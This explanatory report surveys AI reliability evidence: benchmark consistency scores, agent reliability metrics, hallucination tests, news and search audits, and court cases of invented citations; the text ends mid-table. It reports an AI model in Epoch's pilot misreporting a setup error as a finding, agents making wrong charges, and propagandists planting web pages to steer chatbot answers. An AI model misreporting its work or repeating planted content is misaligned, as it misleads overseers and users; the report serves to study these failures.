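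The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which only requires a model to succeed at least once. Family pass^4 is much stricter because the model must be right on repeated runs and across the closely related prompts in the family. The top five averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

On a strict reading, family pass^4 requires four correct runs of each of four prompts, or sixteen correct answers. The published scores fit that reading. A model that fails 4% of single attempts would get at least one of four answers wrong no more than about 16% of the time, so if the score required only four correct answers, none of the top five should have scored much below 84%, but one scored 80.5%. On the strict reading, it is a coincidence that the best score is almost exactly 0.98 to the fourth power.

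If the sixteen answers were independent, success rates of 96% to 98% would give family scores of only 52% to 72%. The real scores are far higher, so the failures must be concentrated in particular families. They are also concentrated by type, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors involving text and symbols. This is fairly good news for anyone deciding where to use a model, because keeping it away from pictures is easier than distrusting everything it produces.

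Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly for their difficulty to models, so the failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. They started from social-media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They then wrote new seed questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. Each seed also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in such a capable system. On a random sample of easy questions, current models would surely score above 92.4%. The gap between being right once and being right every time is more informative, because both scores come from the same questions.

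That gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best of the 18 models to 80.1 for the worst. The twelve models that Kelly and colleagues chart all scored at least 98.5% on succeeding once per family, but the lowest score for consistent success was 18.6%. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and its GPT-6.2 Sol second, ahead of Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. A claim that "AI" passes or fails this exam is therefore not very informative unless it names the model.

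### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Humanity's First Exam consists of single questions answered without tools. An agent that books flights can fail in more ways, and its mistakes do more than misinform. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), draws its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set limits on failure. It divides reliability into four dimensions and defines twelve metrics.

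| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

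Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, where it talks to simulated customers and changes their bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent did each task five times. In further runs, the team reworded instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

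The metric for consistent outcomes starts from $p$, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. The variance of a yes-or-no result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = (2p-1)^2$

An agent that succeeds at a task half the time scores 0 for consistency on that task, one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The researchers chose this scoring to measure consistency separately from accuracy. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the others, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Their accuracy is equal, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.36.

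Five runs is a small sample for measuring consistency, so the metric somewhat overstates how consistent erratic agents are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task will sometimes succeed four or five times in five by luck, and across many such tasks its average score would be 0.2 instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues also corrected a mistake in this calculation after readers of an earlier version spotted it, so figures quoted from early copies may be wrong.

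Even with this advantage, outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. The kinds of action they took were more consistent between runs than the order in which they took them, and the amount of computation they used on a task varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

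Much of this variation occurred with the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model draws tokens, set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting for models that allow it. Runs still differed because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chips add numbers, and that order can change with the load on the server. Marcus wants engineers to make determinism their central mission, and these results show that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to achieve it.

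Reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription", caused more trouble than broken tools. Most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, although the researchers tested only a limited range of these. Sensitivity to rewording varied considerably between models, and the latest ones did modestly better. This makes it harder to test an agent before deployment, because customers will not use the tester's wording.

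### Knowing which answers to check

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80% confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped tasks by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps. They also measured discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. For this, they took every pair of one success and one failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence.

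An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating well between its successes and failures, and the reverse is also possible. If it succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 20 failures. A person with time to check only 20 tasks would have to pick them at random and would catch about four errors. If the agent instead reports 60% for every success and 50% for every failure, it is badly calibrated, but the person could check the 20 tasks with the lower confidence and catch every error. Calibration helps people decide whether to use the agent, while discrimination helps them decide which of its answers to check.

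Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its overall success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models. The GAIA result bears more directly than any other in these tests on Marcus's complaint that the errors are unpredictable. People who check the work on such tasks still have to spread their effort across many answers instead of concentrating on the likely failures.

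Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall reliability score, arguing that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's public dashboard, reports moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks. These small gains are more surprising than they look, because higher accuracy should raise the score. Predictability is measured by the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared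 difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that always states its own average success rate gets 0.84 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time, although in both cases its confidence is useless for picking out errors.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, a single task is worth almost four percentage points. The researchers ran each benchmark with one "scaffold", the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might have given different results. A language model judged the safety violations. The choice of metrics and how to combine them was partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings people prefer. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5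 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also no longer the leading ones by December 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable if it works alone.

### Factual tests that let a model decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models' factual recall and whether they decline to answer when they don't have the answer. The benchmark has 6,000 short questions in 42 subjects, including law, health and software. The questions are hard. For example, one requires the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). Models have no access to search and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

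A second model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Declining to answer does not lower the score, which removes most of the incentive to guess that ordinary grading creates. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8.

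GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but both scored below Claude 4.1 Opus because they guessed so often when they did not know. Jackson and colleagues measure this habit with a hallucination rate:

$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{partly correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{not attempted}}$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get fully right, which also include those it declined or answered only in part. It was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model with a much lower accuracy of 16%.

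HalluHard is closer to how people use chatbots when something is at stake. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. A second language model then played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three answers. The researchers told the models to support their factual claims with citations. For all topics except programming, the researchers' software picked claims from each answer, searched the web for the cited source and read the full text.

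A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source does not exist or does not support what the model attributed to it. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, where citations are rare, Fan and colleagues instead measured the share of answers that contained an invented package, function or installation command.

The lowest rate without web search was 53.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of any system in the test, 30.2% with search, compared with 60.0% without it. On questions about research papers, search cut Claude's share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its share with content that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's share of claims with unsupported content was still 51.6% with search. Finding that a cited paper exists therefore does not show that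 it supports the claim.

A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure, so these rates don't measure the share of statements that are false. The researchers also chose obscure material on purpose. Their judging software makes mistakes too. In a check of about 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about whether a reference was right and 87.9% of decisions about content. The two humans agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so some claims are hard to judge.

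The two tests treat declined questions differently. AA-Omniscience includes them in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so declining lowers the rate. In HalluHard, a model that declines makes no claim, so there is nothing to count. A model that knows little but often says so can do very well on AA-Omniscience and very badly on HalluHard, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The counts of wrong and other answers in the table follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

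| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience: correct, per 100 questions | 16 | 39 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 49 |
| Declined or partly correct | about 62 | about 12 |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | 26% | 81% |
| Wrong as a share of correct and wrong answers | about 58% | about 56% |
| Hallucination rate on HalluHard | 79.5% | 64.8% |

On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 has more than three times the hallucination rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, but when the two models do answer a question, their answers are about equally likely to be wrong. GPT-5 does better than Haiku on HalluHard, which counts only claims the models made. This difference in what is counted probably does not explain the whole reversal, since HalluHard also involves longer answers, citations and different subjects.

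Which of the two rates matters more depends on how the model is used. Someone who will act on whatever the model writes needs to know what share of its claims are wrong. A hospital that can pass unanswered questions to a pharmacist may care more about whether the model declines when it should. A figure for "hallucinations" is of little use to either unless its denominator is given.

In a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues also found that models were more likely to decline to answer when the researchers had invented the artwork or paper than when it was real but obscure. The researchers guess that an obscure item has left some trace in the training data, enough for the model to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right. If so, sceptical users who test a chatbot with made-up names will overestimate how cautious it is.

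### The case that reliability is improving fast

AA-Omniscience offers the best evidence of rapid progress. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company where Jackson and colleagues work, reported a score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. The best score eleven months earlier was 4.8. The gain of 43 points is very large, though the tenfold ratio means little because scores can be negative. To score 48, a model must get at least 48% of the questions right and at most 26% wrong. Between the two results, the company removed questions that models had already mastered. This and other revisions lowered scores by two points on average, so an easier test does not explain the gain.

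Some models are now very good at declining to answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. This means that, of the questions it did not get right, it answered 4.2% wrongly and declined the rest. With an accuracy of at least 45%, it gave at most 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 49 for GPT-5 a year earlier.

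Consistency on hard problems has also improved. Artificial Analysis uses CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions that most physicists could not answer outside their own speciality. It dropped 30 of them from its main index because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts, a perfect pass^5.

The way errors compound also supports the optimists' case. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a test of single steps will barely show the change, but the chance of completing a hundred steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. Error rates that make long tasks impractical for one year's models could therefore fall to a tolerable level in the next year's without any breakthrough. On this view, models become reliable once they are capable enough, and the small gains that Rabanser and colleagues measured up to mid-2026 will soon give way to faster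 improvement.

The optimists are clearly right about factual recall. Marcus's examples from 2022, and even the scores from 2025, are a poor guide to how often the best current models state a false fact when they are allowed to decline. The optimists' case is weaker for agents. Small gains in accuracy compound over an agent's many steps, but Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose for two years while consistency on open-ended tasks stayed low. A model can succeed steadily on physics problems with a definite answer and still behave erratically on tasks where it has to decide for itself what to do next. Nobody has yet published the Princeton metrics for the models of autumn 2026, which would do much to settle the question.

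### From benchmarks to real work

Benchmark questions are short and have gradable answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried to find out how well benchmark scores predict performance on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards the group applies to employees.

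Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led this first round in October. Both were near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On Epoch's own tasks, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing mark, because they would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

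A consistency test could miss one of these errors, because the model might have made the same mistake every time it repeated the task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was evaluating other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would have looked plausible to someone who read only GPT-6 Astra's report, and they would have had to check the set-up to learn that it was false.

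Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The benchmarks identified strong models but did not show the large difference between the top two. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first in Humanity's First Exam, where it answered easy questions consistently, but it still scored lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on these work tasks.

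Epoch is a small organisation that chose the tasks and set the standard itself, so a bank or a hospital might see different results. It also dropped a basic chart-making task after finding that Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. If testers remove tasks once models can do them, models will always fall short on the ones that remain. In the November round, however, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

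The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. They tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model asked to check its own work would probably have approved much of it.

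## Audits of chatbots and AI search as the public uses them

An audit tests a product as the public uses it, whereas a benchmark tests a model under conditions that researchers control. Auditors type questions into a chatbot or search engine, save the answers and grade them. The grades reflect the whole service, including the tool that fetches web pages, the company's instructions to the model and the default settings, which on a free account may not select the company's best model. Auditors can seldom tell which part caused a wrong answer, but their results are more relevant than benchmark scores to Marcus's complaint, which is about widely used products.

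### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest audit of news answers. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected about 3,000 answers in May and June 2025, and 271 journalists graded them without knowing which assistant had produced each one. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. An inaccuracy, for example, counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

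Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had at least a minor one.

| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

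The last two rows follow from the published counts. Including misquotations raises the overall figure for accuracy from 17% to 20%.

An answer has a sourcing problem, even if its claim is true, when it gives no source, when the cited page doesn't support the claim, or when nobody can verify what the answer says about its source. In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said that assistants misrepresent news 45% of the time. That overstates the result, because the figure counts correct answers with no link, which don't misrepresent anything. Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest factual errors outside quotations, and without it the figure would be about 34%.

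Many of the factual errors were claims that had once been true. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named him as the current pope in at least one test, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue. The rate was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, which is still high for a simple question (the answer is three). Users can therefore predict some of the risk, because answers about changing stories are more likely to have problems than answers about settled facts.

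The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, when 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. Among answers graded by the BBC, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in 2025. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance given that the BBC graded 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Gemini's share of answers with these accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably hides some progress, but the second round was also easier because it had fewer questions about developing stories.

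The EBU hoped to keep repeating the study. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures in its campaign for AI rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

More recently, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report on this work, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff graded answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old policies and figures as current, or rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. In a handful of cases, a chatbot gave plainly inconsistent answers, which someone who asks only once has no way of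 noticing.

### False claims already in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods that are already spreading online. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots on ten such claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

NewsGuard selects claims that are false and circulating widely, so the 28% figure doesn't mean that 28% of ordinary news answers are false. It also words its prompts in three ways, as Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from a malicious user. A chatbot that complies with the third kind of prompt has failed as a safeguard but has not misled the user, who wanted the falsehood.

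NewsGuard's best-known finding, announced in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), is that chatbots' rate of false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that over that year developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them more willing to respond. The share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share that got a rebuttal of the false claim must also have risen, from 51% to 65%.

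| NewsGuard's audits | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rebutted the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Points per 100 prompts if a falsehood costs 1 | 33 | 30 |
| Points per 100 prompts if a falsehood costs 3 | −3 | −40 |

The last two rows apply the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with one point for a rebuttal and none for declining to answer. The chatbots hardly changed if a falsehood does as much harm as a rebuttal does good, but they became much worse if it does three times as much harm.

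The evidence for this trend is weak. In July 2025 the leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), so most of the year's apparent rise happened in a single month. The products are unlikely to have deteriorated that fast, and the choice of claims probably explains much of the jump. Scores for individual chatbots are based on even less evidence. The Decoder reports error rates for August 2025 of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini. Each chatbot was tested on ten claims worded in three ways, so these rates represent three and five wrong answers out of 30.

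In July 2026 NewsGuard and NPR, the US public broadcaster, tested how six popular chatbots handled 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each story in a neutral and a leading way, without malicious prompts, and also measured what people would have found without a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including one in which Meta AI repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally and mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

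NPR then compared outright failures, in which nothing challenged the false story. Chatbots failed this way less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The comparison favored search engines, because a results page passed if at least one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, and a user might have clicked on a different one. AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for.

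### Planted pages and data voids

A chatbot with web search writes its answer from the pages its search returns. A propagandist can therefore influence the answer without access to the model, just by publishing many pages that tell the same false story in words people are likely to use in their questions. If the event never happened, reputable outlets have had little reason to write about it, and the search may find only the planted pages. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. Planted pages can also end up in the training data of later models.

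The Decoder gives an example from August 2025, when the Russian influence operation Storm-1516 spread a claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A search for that phrase would mostly find pages repeating the claim until somebody published a denial.

NewsGuard argues that some propaganda networks now aim their content at AI models. In *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), it said that Russia's Pravda network, a large group of websites, "was designed to infect the AI models". When NewsGuard tested false claims from the network in May 2025, chatbots repeated the claim or did not respond 24% of the time.

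Others reply that chatbots repeat such pages mainly where little else exists. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper described by NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. NewsGuard's figures also give little sign that chatbots are especially prone to repeating the Pravda network's claims. Chatbots failed on 24% of prompts about those claims in May 2025, compared with 40% and 25% for the claims NewsGuard tested in June and July. The comparison is rough because the claims differed from month to month.

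Planting can work by filling a data void, so both sides could be right about the Grosu story. They disagree about how far the danger extends. If propagandists could outweigh good coverage simply by publishing more pages, no subject would be safe. The evidence so far better fits the narrower view that the danger is greatest for new or obscure stories. Language matters too. NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages and reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). That result can't settle the argument, because state media publish a great deal in those languages and independent outlets publish relatively little.

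If data voids are the main problem, publishing good fact-checks should help. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims before and after it published articles on them. Chatbots evidently don't always include a correction in their answers, even when they could in principle find it.

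### AI summaries in search results

Google puts AI Overviews above ordinary search results, so people see them without choosing to, as they would when opening a chatbot. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages the overview cited.

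In the audit, 11.0% of the claims lacked proper support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%, and for another 1.4% the pages conflicted with each other. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. Like HalluHard, the audit measured faithfulness to sources rather than truth, so even a well-supported claim may repeat a page's mistake.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much worse results for health. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The cited pages supported only about 57% of the statements with a citation, and 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head.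 The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

Differences other than subject also help explain why 43% of cited statements lacked support in one audit and 11% of claims did in the other. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery accepted support from any page cited in the overview, while Agnoli and colleagues checked the citations attached to each statement. The trending searches were mostly short and about sport or entertainment, whereas the health questions averaged 44 words and several came from longer conversations. Agnoli and colleagues also used a less accurate checking program, which agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, although they adjusted their estimate for its errors.

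The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points on the physicians' lists, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Completeness was low partly because HealthBench is a test for chatbots, which can ask a patient for more details, while an overview of about 280 words is likely to leave things out. Harmful content is harder to excuse on those grounds. Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. Agnoli and colleagues used a language model for the grading, but in a sample that physicians also graded, the model agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another.

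Citations did little to help readers spot inaccurate overviews. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. Overviews with no citations were also more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

### Answers to voters' questions

AI companies have been more cautious about politics. Before the British general election of July 2024, researchers put 100 election questions to three chatbots, and Gemini often declined to answer, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Google still seems to hold back. In spring 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery saw AI overviews for only 7.5% of political searches, about half the rate for all subjects. Declining to answer prevents some errors, but it also sends voters to other sources, which may be worse.

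The group Forum AI estimated a "90% chance" that a chatbot's answer to a question about the November 2026 US midterm elections would be "flawed in some material way". Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* accepts that the study raises valid points but argues that the researchers passed off their own biases as expertise. Statement took this argument from the chatbots, which it had asked for comment. A chatbot's defence of itself is weak evidence, but the objection is reasonable. Whether an answer about immigration or abortion has a material flaw depends on what the grader thinks it should include, and graders with different politics will disagree. Forum AI also launched NewsBench, a tool for measuring and improving such answers, alongside the study, so it stood to gain if the chatbots did badly.

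The 90% estimate would be easier to interpret if it separated wrong polling dates from missing context. Full Fact found that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on sensitive civic questions. Although those questions were British, the finding shows how much results depend on the standard used to judge answers. A flawed answer can also leave a voter better informed than before. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) supports that possibility, at least for the people and questions it covers.

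### Who asks, who grades and which version

The broadcasters in the EBU study have an interest in the result, because chatbots compete with them for audiences and use their articles, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to act. But the study has good safeguards against bias. The questions came from audiences, and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. They also published the raw counts, including those favourable to Gemini, so anyone can reanalyse them.

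The results still depended partly on the graders' judgment. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by the German international broadcaster DW of its part in the work, reports notable flaws in 53% of answers, while the BBC found significant issues in 37%. Both tested the same four assistants in English. The BBC's figure includes some extra questions of its own, and each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own articles, but stricter marking by DW probably explains some of the 16-point gap.

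The test was also less natural because each prompt began by asking for one broadcaster's articles, with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Few people ask for news that way. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites also lifted the blocks for the test. An assistant that has to find an article from one publisher has more chances to attach the wrong link, so the 31% figure for sourcing problems may be too high for ordinary use. The instruction probably had less effect on errors such as naming the wrong pope.

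Commercial interest doesn't explain all the bad results. Which?, a British consumer group that doesn't compete with chatbots for news audiences, found that Copilot wrongly said passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, which is untrue for travellers who don't need a visa. News organisations also sometimes report good results. NPR, which took part in the EBU study, published a test in 2026 that was favourable to chatbots.

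NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it markets its services to AI companies. A larger weakness is that NewsGuard chooses the claims it tests. Google objected that the questions in the NPR test were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is true, so nobody can estimate how many people are misled by multiplying NewsGuard's failure rates by the number of chatbot users. The tests are still useful for comparing products on the same claims, and for finding out what happens when someone who has just seen a rumour asks whether it is true.

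Audits go out of date quickly. The EBU study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o, but by the time the report came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced it with a version of GPT-5 as the default. Companies also fix the failures that auditors show them. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches Bing had failed on, those searches stopped producing an AI summary. Repeating those searches would show a large improvement even if Bing were no better on new ones. Full Fact's daily testing catches changes sooner, but a fixed list of questions becomes less informative once the companies have seen it.

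### How 45% and 95% can both be right

The best models get more than 95% of answers right on some benchmarks, including 96% to 98% of single attempts on Humanity's First Exam. These results are compatible with 45% of assistants' news answers having a significant issue, because the two figures measure different things.

Benchmarks and the EBU study differ most in what they count as a fault. A factual benchmark usually gives full marks for a correct answer, with or without a source. In the EBU study, a correct answer with a bad citation or missing context could count among the 45%. The study's closest figure to a benchmark's error rate is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems.

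Answer length explains much of the rest. A benchmark question often has one short answer, while the AI Overviews that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery studied contained about 13 claims each. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims, as it does with the number of steps an agent takes. If errors were independent and 95% of claims were right, about half of such answers would contain an error. If 98.3% of claims were right, 20% of answers would, which matches the accuracy figure in the EBU study. The real shares would be lower because errors cluster, and the answers in the EBU study may have been longer or shorter than an overview. The calculation shows only that many answers can contain an error even when few claims are wrong.

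Benchmark scores also usually come from a company's strongest model, often with extra time to reason, while the EBU tested the free default versions of assistants from 2025. Benchmark questions need answers that stay the same long enough for researchers to grade them, which excludes many of the news stories the assistants handled worst.

The error rate per claim is the relevant measure for someone who wants a single fact from a long answer, such as the date of an election, but someone who pastes the whole answer into a briefing for a minister repeats every error in it.

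## Case records from courts, governments and automated agents

Court records capture a chatbot's errors only after someone has relied on a wrong answer and someone else has noticed the mistake, whereas auditors grade the answers directly. Court records are therefore good evidence that errors get past professionals, but poor evidence of how often this happens.

### Counting invented citations

The fullest record is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI. The material is usually a citation of a judgment that does not exist. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, excludes mere allegations of hallucination, except in some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

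The database had 129 cases around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two-thirds of the cases are American, partly because US court records are easier to search. In the table, the count of US decisions comes from Langham (2026), and the count of those involving lawyers comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

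| US decisions in the database | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
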